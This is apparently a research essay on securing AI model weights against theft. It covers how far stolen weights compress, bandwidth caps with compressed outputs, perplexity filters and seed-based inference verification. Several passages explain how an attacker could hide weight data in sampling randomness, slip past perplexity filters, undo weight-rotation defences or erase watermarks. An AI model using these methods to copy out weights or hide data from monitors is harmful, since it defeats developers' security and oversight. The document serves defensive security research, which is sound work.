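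Qwen2-7B did worse at similar bit counts, which casts some doubt on claims about much larger models. But the comparison isn't fair, because Brown and colleagues repaired Qwen2-7B with only 50 million tokens, about one-ninetieth of the training per parameter that the smaller model received. A thief with a stolen frontier model would have good reason to train it for longer, and nobody has published a test of how much that would help.

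Heavy compression can also make a large model perform worse than a smaller one that has been compressed less. At 1.5 bits per parameter, Qwen2-7B takes up about 1.3 GB and scores 48.5, while Qwen2-1.5B at 2.03 bits takes up about 0.4 GB and scores 55.5. For a thief targeting a frontier model, the smaller alternative may be an open model that anyone can download, and the stolen copy is worth having only if it is still better than that model after compression.

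### The claim of 16 to 100 times

In an earlier workshop version of the work, *How Does LLM Compression Affect Weight Exfiltration Attacks?*, Brown and Mazeika claimed compression of up to 16 times "with minimal trade-offs". The 2026 paper raised the figure to between 16 and 100 times.

The lower figure, 16 times, is roughly right for one small model. A 1.15-bit copy is 14 times smaller than the 16-bit original. The 0.58-bit copy is 28 times smaller, but it scored eight points lower on MMLU. For Qwen2-7B, the mildest compression tested made the model 5.3 times smaller and lowered the score by five points.

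The upper figure is based on Llama-3-70B, which Brown and colleagues suggest might compress to 0.1 bits per parameter, or 160 times. Its 70 billion parameters would then fit in less than 1 GB. They estimated this from weight error, the average squared difference between the original and restored weights. They did not test what the restored model could do because they lacked the resources.

There is a good reason to doubt that such a copy would work. If weights were independent random draws from a bell curve, the smallest error that any code could achieve at R bits per weight would be

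**error / variance of the weights = 2<sup>−2R</sup>**

The formula gives an error of 20% at 1.15 bits per weight and 87% at 0.1 bits, which is little better than replacing every weight with the average. Real weights have some structure, so a code could beat the formula, but it would have to exploit an enormous amount of structure for 0.1 bits to be enough. A low weight error is also weak evidence unless we know how large the weights are, because if they are all close to zero, the error is low even when the code preserves nothing.

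Brown and colleagues tested Pythia-70M, a tiny open model, at very low bit counts, and its performance began to drop sharply at about 0.5 to 0.6 bits. They also found that weight error tended to be smaller in larger Pythia models, which is some evidence that larger models compress better.

Research on how much models can memorise also suggests a limit on how small a stolen copy can be. *Physics of Language Models* (2024) found that small models trained on made-up facts could store at most about 2 bits of knowledge per parameter, even after seeing each fact a thousand times. A file of 0.1 bits per parameter could hold no more than a twentieth of that. Frontier models may store far less than they have room for, and a thief doesn't need facts that are easy to look up, so this is not a strict limit for them. The figure of 100 times is best treated as a conjecture.

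### Facts survive less well than test scores

Experiments in 2026 suggest that a damaged copy loses some abilities much sooner than others. *Physics of Language Models* had already found that 8-bit rounding left stored knowledge intact while 4-bit rounding destroyed more than half of it. *Linger and Lose* (2026) found that, in models of 25 million parameters, every method tested for quantizing a finished model below 4 bits left no measurable factual capacity. But the experiment did not cover methods that learn their own set of levels, the type Brown and colleagues used, and others have made 3-bit models that are usable by the standards of ordinary language tests.

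Long reasoning is also harder to restore after compression. *Train Where the Quantized Model Goes* (2026) describes a test similar to Brown and colleagues' repair. The researchers rounded three Qwen3 models, with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, to 2.79 and 1.88 bits, and the models then scored zero on every mathematics and programming test. Retraining restored 86% of the original performance on questions with short answers, but much less on problems that need long derivations. When a model reasons step by step, its early mistakes carry into later steps. If each step had a 1% chance of a fatal error, only 13% of 200-step solutions would succeed.

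The same pattern appears without any retraining. *ProQuant* (2026) compares several methods on a mixture-of-experts model from the Qwen family.

| Test | Original | Earlier methods, at 2.3 to 2.5 bits |
|---|---|---|
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 96.4 | 93.9 to 95.5 |
| General knowledge (a version of MMLU) | 88.2 | 79.6 to 81.6 |
| Competition mathematics (MATH-500) | 95.4 | 39.8 to 51.8 |
| Graduate science questions (GPQA) | 55.1 | 30.8 to 36.4 |
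| Use of software tools (BFCL) | 63.0 | 29.8 to 30.2 |

The last three rows test abilities closer to what makes a frontier model worth stealing, and on each of those tests even the best of the earlier methods lost roughly a third to a half of the original score. A thief who ran only the first two tests would miss this damage. *ProQuant*'s own method did better, averaging 67 and 61 across the tests on two Qwen models at only 1.5 bits, so some of the damage comes from the method rather than the bit count. *Quantization Degradation in Large Language Models* (2026), which covered 76 combinations of model, method and bit count, also found that the damage at a given number of bits varied widely with the size of the model, the method and the task.

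Methods that compress models to about one bit per weight are also improving. *ShamAN-Q* (Mei, Kim and colleagues, 2026) matched an earlier method's one-bit result on a 0.6-billion-parameter model using 0.8 bits per weight. Any estimate of the smallest useful copy is therefore likely to fall.

### A model with 2.8 trillion parameters

Nobody has published a repeat of Brown and colleagues' full experiment on a frontier-size model. The closest evidence comes from people who want to run Kimi K3, a 2026 open model from Moonshot AI, on cheaper machines. K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, and Moonshot trained it to use 4-bit weights, according to its model card on Hugging Face. The full file is 1.56 TB, which averages about 4.5 bits per parameter because some parts stay at higher precision.

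Unsloth, a company that specialises in compressing open models, gives results for several of its smaller versions in its *Kimi K3* guide. The main measure is how often a smaller version's first choice for the next token matches the original's. The last row of the table below describes the smallest working version found, which comes from vcruz305's *Kimi K3 GGUF*.

| Version of Kimi K3 | Size | Bits per parameter | Same first choice as the original | Time to send at 1 TB a day |
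|---|---|---|---|---|
| As released | 1.56 TB | 4.5 | 100% | 37 hours |
| Unsloth, "2-bit" | 861 GB | 2.5 | 90.4% | 21 hours |
| Unsloth, "1-bit" | 594 GB | 1.7 | 78.9% | 14 hours |
| vcruz305 | 330 GB | 0.95 | 73.7% | 8 hours |

The last agreement figure comes from a different set of texts, so it isn't strictly comparable with Unsloth's.

According to vcruz305, the 330 GB copy solved 94.5% of the problems on HumanEval, a programming test, the same as the original. It scored 92.5% on the AIME mathematics competition, compared with the original's 96%, and 79.5% on MMLU, compared with 85%. If these results are right, a very large model can keep most of its reasoning ability at just under one bit per parameter, which the smaller models above could not. But the results come from a single uploader who has not published the method, and HumanEval has only 164 short problems, which most models can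 now solve.

Another uploader, qtum, measured perplexity, roughly the number of tokens a model is choosing between at each step, for three versions in *Kimi K3 GGUF*, using the same text and machine. The original scored 1.35, Unsloth's 594 GB version 1.88, and a 540 GB version 1.96. A score as low as 1.35 on Wikipedia articles suggests that K3 had memorised much of the test, so part of the increase may reflect forgotten text rather than lost skill. The 330 GB version scored 5.36 on a much longer stretch of the same collection. The two tests aren't directly comparable, but a gap that large suggests more damage than the benchmark scores show.

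qtum's smallest working version also left out 64 of the 896 experts in each layer, with no measurable effect. Some experts do very little, and in one layer the busiest handled more than a thousand times as many tokens as the least used. A thief can therefore save space by leaving parts out as well as by rounding. A cruder conversion at 1.125 bits per weight made the model useless, with a perplexity of 500,000.

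The 330 GB copy is 17 times smaller than K3 would be at 16 bits, which fits the lower end of Brown and colleagues' claim. But it is only 4.7 times smaller than the file a thief would find on a server. Applying the full 16-fold reduction to a 4-bit file counts the saving from 16 bits to 4 twice.

RAND's advice to treat the weights as no more than a tenth of their size in memory is ambiguous in the same way. A tenth of K3's released file is 156 GB, or 0.45 bits per parameter, and no published copy of a large model comes close to that. If an operator kept K3 at 16 bits, a tenth would be 560 GB, and the 330 GB copy is well below that. A defender would be safer assuming a fixed number of bits per parameter, whatever format the server uses. Half a bit per parameter would leave some margin below today's results. For K3 that is 175 GB, which a thief could send in just over four hours under a cap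 of 1 TB a day.

Retraining after the theft might allow an even smaller copy, but standard training methods need about 16 bytes of memory per parameter. For K3 that is 45 TB, which would fill 560 chips with 80 GB each. A state or a large company could easily get these chips, and a criminal group could perhaps rent them. The thief must also compress the weights inside the victim's data centre before sending anything. Brown and colleagues point out that this work could alert the defender, although a patient attacker might do it in small pieces.

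### Making the weights harder to steal

A developer can influence how well a model compresses. *Training Dynamics Impact Post-Training Quantization Robustness* (2025) found that the damage from rounding weights to 3 bits grew as the learning rate, the size of each training step, fell towards the end of training. In SmolLM3, a small open model, some later training stages increased the damage and others reduced it.

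Brown and colleagues tried to make model weights harder to compress. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on a further 100 million tokens with a penalty for correlations between the rows of each table of weights, since less correlated rows look more random. The weights became 3 to 10% harder to compress, though the measurements were noisy. A gain of 10% would lengthen an eight-hour theft by 48 minutes. They measured the gain by the error in the weights, so it is unclear whether a repaired copy would be any worse. Commercial pressure works against this defence, because a developer that wants to serve a model cheaply at 4 bits has to train it to tolerate rounding.

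Their second defence changes the weights at regular intervals without changing the model's answers, an idea that Buck Shlegeris proposed in 2023. Some pairs of tables of weights affect the answers only through their product, so the server can alter both tables and keep the product the same, just as 6 × 4 and 12 × 2 both make 24. Pieces that a thief takes on different days then no longer fit together.

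Brown and colleagues found a way around this defence. Since the product never changes, an attacker can use it to convert pieces stolen on different days to a common form. In their single-layer test, a few dozen training steps then made the stolen layer work. Recovering every layer at once was much harder, so the defence may still hinder a thief. Adding noise to the weights made the conversion nearly 50% less accurate, but it also lowered MMLU performance by 6%, and they expected a sophisticated attacker to filter out the noise. The defence also doesn't help if the thief can save one complete compressed copy inside the data centre and send it out gradually.

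The researchers favoured a forensic watermark as a defence. This is a pattern of tiny changes to the weights that records which server held the copy and when. The mark holds 128 bits, and adding it to a layer takes about a tenth of a second on one Nvidia A100 chip. After the model had trained on another 1.2 million tokens, fewer than 3% of the mark's bits were wrong, and an error-correcting code recovered the full message.

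That test was mild compared with the repair in their own attack, which used 40 to 800 times as many tokens. They did not try to remove the mark. Compressing the model to about one bit per parameter may also erase it, because lossy compression discards small differences between weights. However, a mark spread over many weights could survive some of this.

A watermark doesn't slow the theft, but it can show where a stolen copy came from, which would help the developer fix the security flaw and take the thief to court. To check for the watermark, the developer must be able to read the suspect model's weights. That is possible if the thief publishes the file, but not if the thief runs the model in private, as an intelligence agency probably would.

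## How far legitimate outputs can be compressed

Defenders can use compression too, by shrinking the answers that customers receive. A cap can't be lower than the traffic the service needs. If the answers take up a tenth of the space, the operator can cut the cap to a tenth, and copying out the weights takes ten times as long. The thief's payload doesn't shrink along with the answers, because a well-compressed copy of the weights looks random and will not compress again. With both kinds of compression included,

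**days to steal = (size of weights × compressed share of weights) / (daily output × compressed share of output)**

Compressing legitimate outputs helps prevent weight theft only if the operator also lowers the bandwidth cap. If the cap stays the same, compression frees bandwidth that a thief can use to send out the weights.

Ordinary compression programs help a little. In *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits*, gzip and three similar programs reduced WildChat, a collection of real ChatGPT conversations, to between 36% and 49% of its original size. Language models can do several times better because they predict the next token well, and a predictable token takes very few bits to send.

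### Arithmetic coding

Arithmetic coding uses predictions to compress an entire message into a range of numbers between 0 and 1. The sender and the receiver run the same language model, which gives a probability to every possible next token. At each step, the sender divides the current range among the possible tokens in proportion to their probabilities and keeps the part for the actual next token.

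A predictor might give the three tokens of a message probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/2. If the first token corresponds to the lower half of the range from 0 to 1, the range narrows to 0–0.5. If the second corresponds to the third quarter of that range, it narrows to 0.25–0.375. If the third corresponds to the lower half of that, it narrows to 0.25–0.3125. The final range is 1/16 wide, the product of the three probabilities. The binary fractions that start with 0.0100 fill exactly this range, so the sender transmits the four bits 0100.

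The receiver sees that the number lies between 0 and 0.5 and writes down the first token. It then runs the predictor on that token to get the next set of probabilities, finds which part contains the number, and continues in the same way. The tokens cost one, two and one bits. In general, if the predictor gives a token probability p,

**cost of the token in bits = −log<sub>2</sub> p**

A token with a probability of 99% takes 0.014 bits to encode, and one with a probability of 1% takes 6.6 bits. According to *Information Capacity* (2025), rounding adds only a bit or two to the whole message, and the limited precision of the arithmetic adds a tiny amount more.

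The average cost therefore depends on how well the predictor anticipates the model that writes the answers. If the strong model chooses each token x with probability P(x) and the predictor gives it Q(x), the average cost is the cross-entropy between them:

**average bits per token = −Σ P(x) log<sub>2</sub> Q(x)**

Suppose the strong model writes "yes" 90% of the time and "no" 10% of the time, while the predictor assigns them probabilities of 60% and 40%. Encoding each answer then takes 0.80 bits on average. A predictor with the correct probabilities would need 0.47 bits, which is the randomness in the strong model's choice. The other 0.33 bits are the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the extra data needed because the predictor's probabilities are wrong.

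### A weaker model outside the boundary

The receiver needs the predictor to decode. Because the receiver sends plain text to the whole internet, a tight cap cannot protect any model it holds. The strong model therefore can't be the predictor, since its weights would have to be outside the boundary. In his Redwood Research proposal, Greenblatt suggested using a weaker model whose theft would matter less, such as an open model or one from an earlier generation. For GPT-5, he suggested GPT-4 or GPT-3.5.

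The design has an inner data centre, which holds the strong model, and an outer one, which serves customers. Both hold the weak model.

1. The outer data centre receives a question, gives it an identification number and sends both inside, with a random seed if the answer involves random choices.
2. The strong model writes the answer, using the seed.
3. The inner data centre compresses the answer by arithmetic coding, with the weak model as the predictor.
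4. The compressed answer and the number cross the capped link.
5. The outer data centre decodes the answer with its own copy of the weak model and sends it to the customer.

The seed, like the prompt, travels inwards, so it doesn't count against the outbound cap. If both sides use the same random numbers, sending the strong model's random choices might take few bits. Greenblatt was not certain which coding scheme would achieve this, but he thought the number of bits needed might be only the KL divergence, which is 0.33 bits in the example above.

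Training can make the two models more similar. Greenblatt proposed training the weak model to imitate the strong one, and training the strong one to write briefly and avoid differing needlessly from what the weak one would write. He noted that speculative decoding, a common way to speed up language models, has a very similar structure, in which a small model drafts tokens and the large one checks them. A developer that already uses speculative decoding has a suitable small model on its inference servers.

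The better the weak model imitates the strong one, the better it compresses the strong model's outputs, but the more it is worth stealing. If it matched the strong model perfectly, it would be as good as a copy, stored where the bandwidth cap does not protect it.

Fabien Roger tested the idea for Greenblatt's 2024 post with Pythia models, a family of small open models. He trained a larger model on Alpaca, a set of instructions with answers, then trained a smaller model on the larger one's answers. On fresh questions, he measured how many bits per token encoding the larger model's answers with the smaller model would take. The figure was below 1 bit per token, and for a given difference in size, it fell as both models grew.

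Greenblatt had hoped to compress outputs to 0.1 bits per token, but Roger's results made that look unlikely without further measures, such as training the larger model to be predictable. Roger's test was also easy, because the larger model always chose its most likely token, which added no randomness.

### Real conversations

The most detailed measurements come from *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits*. To test exact compression, Rinberg's team sorted LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of a million real chatbot conversations, into 50 groups by topic. They used the open model Mistral-7B as the predictor, trained a separate LoRA adapter for each of ten of the groups, and compressed conversations that the adapters had not seen.

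| Predictor | Average compressed share | Share for code and technical chat |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B alone | 0.18 | 0.28 |
| With an adapter for a different topic | 0.13 | 0.20 |
| With an adapter chosen from the prompt | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| With the adapter for the right topic | 0.09 | 0.10 |

Adapters for the wrong topic achieved more than half of the average gain, so much of what the adapters learned was the general style of chatbot conversations. On WildChat, the right adapter reduced the share from 0.17 to 0.10.

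The software that chose an adapter from the prompt picked the right topic only 55% of the time, but this worsened compression only slightly because neighbouring topics resemble each other. Accuracy rose to 72% when the software was also given the answer, but the outer data centre has only the prompt when it starts to decode. The inner data centre could instead try all ten adapters on the finished answer and send the number of the best one. This would add four bits, which is negligible compared with the thousand or so bits of a compressed 800-token answer.

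The paper suggests that chatbot text is about twice as compressible as Wikipedia, but it compares chat logs compressed with adapters to Wikipedia compressed without them. Without adapters, the two compressed to almost the same share of their original size, 0.18 for chat logs and 0.176 for Wikipedia. With adapters, chat logs fell to 0.09 and Wikipedia only to 0.148. The advantage of chatbot text therefore comes from how well a predictor can learn its patterns. A developer who trains a predictor on its own model's answers might do better, since the public logs mix the output of many models.

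These shares are relative to about 15 bits per token, the size of a token sent as a number from Mistral's vocabulary. A share of 0.09 is about 1.4 bits per token. At that rate, an operator who now sends plain text, at about 32 bits per token, would cut its traffic to about 4% of its current volume.

### Shorter answers

Exact compression preserves every word, which customers rarely need. Rinberg's team asked Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's largest model of late 2025, to solve problems from the AIME mathematics competition and then rewrite each solution as briefly as possible while keeping enough to infer the answer. The team then compressed the results using Mistral-7B without adapters.

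The original solutions had a compressed share of 0.073. Generating ten solutions and keeping the most compressible one reduced this to 0.063. A single brief rewrite reduced it to 0.039, and the best of ten rewrites reduced it to 0.034, measured against the full original solution.

Rewriting a solution to be shorter saves less bandwidth than the change in length suggests, because it removes easily predicted phrases such as "Step 1" and "Therefore", which already compressed to almost nothing, and leaves the equations, which are harder to predict. With the smaller model Claude Haiku 4.5, a typical solution of 2,100 characters compressed to 5.3% of its size, and a rewrite of 590 characters compressed to 9.5%. Making the text 3.6 times shorter therefore only halved the compressed size.

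Choosing the most compressible version changed accuracy by no more than a few percentage points, but the test checked only the final answers. A student who wants an explanation may find compressed notes useless, and nobody has tested how well a model outside the boundary could expand them into a full answer.

### Ten yes-or-no answers

Rinberg's team also tried to avoid sending the answer at all. In question-asking compression, a weak model outside the boundary attempts the problem, writes ten yes-or-no questions about its solution, receives the strong model's answers and revises its work. The inner data centre can run the same weak model on the same prompt to get the same questions, so the questions don't have to cross the boundary and only the ten answers leave, at one bit each.

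For example, Haiku asked whether "10 times more than the fourth friend" in a word problem meant adding ten times the fourth friend's number. Opus answered no, and Haiku corrected its mistake. A full Opus solution to an AIME problem averages 1,083 tokens, or about 18,000 bits, so ten bits are 0.06% of the full solution. For short programming tasks, the figure is 0.37%.

Among the problems that Haiku had failed and Opus could solve, Haiku solved 23% to 72% on the easier tests and 7% to 38% on the harder ones after Opus answered its questions. Haiku might have improved simply by rechecking its work, so the researchers also ran a control in which Haiku answered its own questions.

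| Test | Problems | Recovered when Haiku answers | Recovered when Opus answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 110 | 19.1% | 23.3% |
| Algebra (MATH) | 85 | 28.6% | 27.5% |
| Geometry (MATH) | 51 | 28.1% | 37.3% |
| Number theory (MATH) | 12 | 66.7% | 72.2% |
| Graduate science (GPQA) | 15 | 40.0% | 40.0% |
| Competition mathematics (AIME) | 34 | 10.8% | 6.9% |
| Short Python programs (MBPP) | 44 | 36.4% | 37.9% |
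| Expert questions (Humanity's Last Exam) | 206 | 6.5% | 7.9% |

Across all 557 problems, Haiku recovered about 118 with Opus's answers and about 107 with its own answers as a control, so roughly 90% of the improvement did not require the stronger model. The headline figure of 72% comes from a test with only 12 problems, on which Haiku alone reached 67%.

The paper gives only weak evidence for its claim that Opus's answers matter more on the harder tests. The answers added about 1.5 percentage points on the Python and expert questions and made the AIME result worse. The gains were larger when Opus also wrote the questions, reaching 51.5% on the Python tasks. In a real system, those questions would also have to cross the boundary, and they would take up far more than ten bits.

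Opus's answers can matter little to the result. In one published transcript, Haiku asked whether $16 was the correct total for a shopping problem. It was, but Opus said no, and Haiku's revised answer was still right.

The paper also contradicts itself on whether Opus saw the correct answers. The main text says it did, while an appendix says the main results relied on Opus's own solutions. In a variant where Opus definitely used its own solutions and a judge could end the exchange early, the recovery rate across the eight tests averaged 22.0% with Opus answering and 21.9% with Haiku answering. These averages include problems that Opus had also failed. Asking 100 questions instead of ten produced small, inconsistent gains.

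The researchers suggest using the method as the first stage of a cascade. If ten answers are not enough, the inner data centre sends a brief rewrite, and if that also falls short, it sends the full text with exact compression. Most of the total would then come from the last stage. If ten bits were enough for 80% of responses, at a share of 0.0006, and the other 20% needed exact compression at 0.09, the average share would be 0.018. That is a fifth of the share for exact compression alone, but about 30 times the ten-bit share.

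### The gain in days

The table below converts each share into the time needed to steal 1 TB of weights from a service that sends 1 TB of text a day. Without compression, the theft would take one day. The times assume about two bytes per token of uncompressed text, as in Rinberg's one-day estimate, and a bandwidth cap equal to the compressed traffic.

| Compression of the answers | Compressed share | Days to steal 1 TB |
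|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B alone, chat logs | 0.18 | 5.6 |
| Adapter chosen from the prompt, chat logs | 0.10 | 10 |
| Adapter for the right topic, chat logs | 0.09 | 11 |
| Roger's experiment, at 1 bit per token | 0.06 | 16 |
| Best of ten brief rewrites, AIME | 0.034 | 29 |
| Greenblatt's hope of 0.1 bits per token | 0.006 | 160 |
| Ten yes-or-no answers, where they work | 0.0037 to 0.0006 | 270 to 1,670 |

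*Text Compression Can Help Secure Model Weights* (Rinberg, 2026) gives rounder and mostly lower figures of 5 to 10 days for exact compression, 10 to 20 for rewriting and 250 for question-asking. For a private 100 MB adapter behind a cap of 1 GB a day, Rinberg estimates that exact compression extends the theft from 2.4 hours to between half a day and a day.

Compressing the weights can cancel the whole gain from compressing outputs. At 8 bits per parameter, a 1 TB file holds a trillion parameters. If a thief compressed them to half a bit each, the cautious assumption suggested earlier, the file would shrink to 62.5 GB. Sending it under a cap of 90 GB a day would take just under 17 hours, compared with 11 days for the uncompressed weights. Output compression would still slow the theft by a factor of 11, since without it the compressed weights could be sent in an hour and a half.

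The share also varies with what customers ask for. Role-play conversations compressed to 0.05 of their original size and general chat to 0.11. Random text barely compresses, and anyone can ask a chatbot for a page of random characters. If such requests made up a tenth of the output, the overall share would rise from 0.09 to about 0.18, and the operator would have to delay answers or double the cap. A thief with customer accounts could send such requests to force this choice.

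### Computing power and delay

Compressing every answer with a predictor requires additional chips. In *High-Throughput LLM-Based Compression and What It Takes*, Adams, Neubauer and colleagues (2026) compressed text with Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small model, on an Nvidia A100. Their fastest run processed 181 KB of text per second and made it 7.17 times smaller. A site that sends 1 TB of text a day produces 11.6 MB per second, so it would need about 64 A100s for compression alone. If speed falls in proportion to model size, a predictor as large as Mistral-7B would need roughly 900.

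Better software may reduce these numbers. In one set-up, Adams and colleagues found that the arithmetic coder took up 97% of the running time, leaving at most 3% for the language model. The process became 19 times faster when the coder computed only the correct token's part of the range instead of handling the probabilities of the whole vocabulary.

A 7-billion-parameter predictor also needs only about 22% as much arithmetic per token as a strong model such as Kimi K2, which uses 32 billion parameters for each token. But the predictor has to run on both sides of the boundary and read the prompts as well as the answers.

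Decoding adds some delay because the receiver must recover each token before it can predict the next. Packet overhead is a bigger problem, because customers expect to see an answer as the model writes it, so the data has to be sent in short messages. At 0.1 bits per token, ten tokens from each of 128 answers come to 16 bytes, while the addressing and encryption on an ordinary packet take up 62 bytes. Compression this strong would therefore be wasted without the compact protocol and large batches that Greenblatt proposed.

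### Matching predictions exactly

Arithmetic coding can fail if the sender and receiver compute even slightly different probabilities. The receiver may then pick the wrong token, which changes the context for every later prediction and ruins the rest of the message. Such differences are common because chips round as they calculate, and different hardware or software may add the same numbers in a different order, which can change the rounded result.

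In *Synchronizing Probabilities in Model-Driven Lossless Compression*, Adler and Tang (2026) compressed 150 short files with Llama 3.1 on one Apple laptop and tried to decode them on another with a newer chip. Plain arithmetic coding recovered none of the files.

PMATIC handles small differences between the sender's and receiver's probabilities by having both sides round each probability to one of a small number of values. Two slightly different probabilities usually round to the same value, except near the boundary between two values. The sender therefore uses a helper bit to signal when a probability is close to a boundary, in which case both sides use the boundary itself. The helper bits add little to the compressed size because they are nearly always zero, but coarse rounding makes the predictions worse.

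The setting that recovered every file raised the compressed share of a standard sample of Wikipedia from 0.078 to 0.249. In the one-terabyte example, that increase would cut the delay from 13 days to four. A milder setting, with a share of 0.135, again recovered no files.

An operator can probably avoid most of this overhead, because it owns both data centres and can install the same chips and software in each. Rinberg's team also reports a lower overhead for PMATIC on text that was very easy to predict. Transcripts of the question-asking exchanges took 0.75 bits per token, compared with a theoretical minimum of 0.45.

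A checksum would let the outer data centre detect a failed message and request it again uncompressed. For an 800-token answer compressed to 1,120 bits, a 32-bit checksum adds 3%. If 1% of answers failed and the inner data centre resent them at 17 bits per token, traffic would rise by another 12%. These failures inconvenience customers but don't weaken the cap, because the limiter counts every byte, whether or not anyone can decode it.

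Hu and Tang (2026), in *A Model-Driven Lossless Compression Algorithm Resistant to Mismatch*, raise the separate objection that sending the predictor to the receiver may use more data than this kind of compression saves. That matters little here because the operator can install the weak model on both sides once, and it never has to leave through the capped link.

### Silent errors and media

Checksums can't catch the errors of lossy methods, because the message arrives intact even when the answer is worse. In one common failure of question-asking, Haiku used its questions to check each step of a solution that started from a wrong set-up, and Opus confirmed every step. On programming tasks, Haiku's questions were often about details such as type hints (optional labels in the code) instead of its actual bug. Opus's answers can also mislead Haiku when Opus is wrong.

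A customer would see a confident answer in all these cases. Rinberg writes that question-asking is not ready for production and that silent failures are unacceptable in most sensitive settings. The inner data centre could reduce the risk by simulating the weak model's revised answer and comparing it with the strong model's own, but this works only if both copies of the weak model behave identically. The tests also covered only problems with checkable answers. For advice or creative writing, it is hard even to define a successful recovery.

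None of these methods shrinks pictures, audio or video, which are usually already compressed when they leave the model's servers. As the text shrinks, media make up more of the traffic that the cap must allow. Suppose a site sends 1 TB of text and 100,000 images of 1 MB each per day. The images make up 9% of the total. If the text is compressed to 90 GB, a factor of about 11, the images make up more than half, and the total falls from 1.1 TB to 190 GB, a factor of only about six. Having a separate model generate the pictures, as suggested earlier, would avoid this, because the protected model would send only a written description.

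## How checking outputs reduces what can be hidden in them

A bandwidth cap limits how many bytes leave but not what they contain, so a thief who controls the inference servers can fill the allowance with pieces of the weights. If the operator also checks the answers, the thief has to hide those pieces in text that passes the check, and far fewer fit. In Brown and colleagues' formula for exfiltration time, checking lowers s, the fraction of output that can carry hidden data.

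### Filters for improbable text

A compromised server can hide stolen data in the wording of its answers. The answers still read normally, but an accomplice who receives them may be able to recover the data.

*Using an LLM perplexity filter to detect weight exfiltration* (Karvonen, 2024) proposes having a small language model read all outgoing text and block or flag any that it rates as too improbable. Weights written out as text would look like gibberish, so the filter would catch them. Karvonen calculated that copying 2 TB of weights would take 2,000 days if only 1 GB a day got past the filter.

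The calculation assumes that text that passes the filter carries no stolen data. A commenter on *Using an LLM perplexity filter to detect weight exfiltration* objected that anyone who controls the servers can encode any data in the randomness that natural text still has.

Suppose the filter passes an answer only if the small model could compress it to C bits or fewer. The small model must then give each passing answer a probability of at least 2<sup>−C</sup>. Probabilities can't add up to more than 1, so at most 2<sup>C</sup> different answers can pass, and a thief can hide at most C bits in each. Compressing the answer to C bits would give the same limit. Mistral-7B compressed chat logs to 0.18 of their original size, so a filter of that quality could let through up to 180 GB of hidden data per terabyte of traffic. At 1 TB a day, a thief could take 2 TB of weights in 11 days instead of 2,000.

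The critic concluded that compressing the text is strictly better than testing whether it is compressible, because simple hardware can then enforce the limit. That seems right if the thief controls every server. A reply in the same discussion pointed out that a filter based on such a test may still help against a thief who controls only some of the machines, and that the operator can run it before compressing the text. The filter also leaves the answers unchanged and can run after they have been sent, so customers don't have to wait for it.

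A better filter of the same kind would not solve the problem. *Verifying LLM Inference to Prevent Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025), the source of the earlier one-day estimate, restates a 2002 theorem by Hopper, Langford and von Ahn. Under this theorem, for any practical test of the text, some method can hide almost as many bits as the text's natural randomness allows, and the test will flag the result barely more often than it flags honest text. The theorem assumes only that ordinary cryptography works, although the hiding method may be too slow to use. The defender's best option is therefore to remove the randomness.

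### Recomputing the answer

Computers generate "random" numbers from a starting number called a seed, and the same seed always gives the same sequence. If the operator records the seed behind each answer, a second machine can repeat the random choices and check whether the first machine made the same ones. This check is called inference verification, and in Rinberg and colleagues' design it has four steps.

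1. A trusted gateway records every prompt, answer and seed, along with the version of the model and its software.
2. An isolated verification server takes a secret random sample of these records.
3. For each position in a sampled answer, it works out which token the seed prescribes and scores the token that was actually sent.
4. It reports unlikely tokens to the security team.

Checking an answer takes less computing time than writing it. The verification server already has the whole text, so it can compute the scores for every position in one parallel pass, the prefill described at the start. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025), a companion paper on the same method, gives the throughput of prefill as three to five times that of writing the text token by token. Checking one answer in a hundred should therefore add less than 1% to computing costs.

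The sample of answers to check can be small. If 1% of answers carry hidden data, a random sample of 460 has a 99% chance of including at least one that does, however many answers the service sends. Even if every token carried its maximum of about 17 bits, an 800-token answer would hold only 1.7 KB, so a thief would need about 580 million answers to steal 1 TB. A server that checked one answer in a million would examine several hundred of them.

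Most modern inference software chooses tokens by Gumbel-max sampling. It gives each possible token a random number derived from the seed, adds this to the model's score for the token, and picks the token with the highest total. Here is a made-up example with three candidates.

| Token | Model's score | Random number from the seed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| large | 3.0 | 0.2 | 3.2 |
| big | 2.6 | 1.1 | 3.7 |
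| huge | 1.0 | 0.5 | 1.5 |

The seed prescribes "big". A text filter would see nothing wrong with "large", which the model rates as the likeliest word. But a verification server with the seed can see that "large" fell 0.5 short of winning. Karvonen and colleagues use this gap as their basic score. Rinberg and colleagues convert it into a likelihood, by assuming that small errors in the totals follow a bell curve. In Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues' version, the formula is

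**score = ln Φ(−gap / (σ√2))**

where σ is the assumed size of the errors and Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a number. A token that matches the prescribed one has a gap of zero and a score of −0.69. The score falls as the gap grows, and the operator sets a threshold for flagging by running the test on honest traffic.

### What an accepted answer can still carry

A mismatch between the two machines' totals doesn't prove that something is wrong, because the rounding differences that also cause trouble for compression can make the totals differ. In arithmetic that keeps three digits, adding 0.4 to 100 gives 100, and adding 0.4 again still gives 100. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and 100 plus 0.8 rounds to 101. A chip may change the order of its additions depending on how many other requests it is handling, so even the same machine can give different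 results at different times. Karvonen and colleagues cite an experiment in which 1,000 runs of one prompt through a large Qwen model, with no random sampling, produced 80 different answers.

One changed token alters everything after it, which is why so many whole answers differ. If the verification server instead scores each token given the preceding text of the actual answer, few tokens differ. Karvonen and colleagues found that over 98% of tokens matched exactly. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues measured mismatches on 0.40% to 1.75% of tokens in four models. Most mismatches occurred where the top two totals were nearly tied. The mismatch rate was 10% to 40% where those totals were within about 0.04 of each other, and under 0.1% where they were more than about 2.2 apart.

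The verification server has to forgive these near-ties, and a thief can use them. If it would accept any of four tokens at some position, the server's choice among them can carry two bits. With |A<sub>t</sub>| as the number of acceptable tokens at position t,

**hidden data in an accepted answer ≤ sum over all positions of log<sub>2</sub> |A<sub>t</sub>|**

A position with only one acceptable token can carry no hidden information, because log<sub>2</sub> 1 is zero. If an 800-token answer has two acceptable tokens at 16 positions and one everywhere else, it can carry at most 16 hidden bits, compared with about 13,800 if nobody checks it. This is the general leakage bound, with the number of answers that would pass the check replacing the number of possible transcripts.

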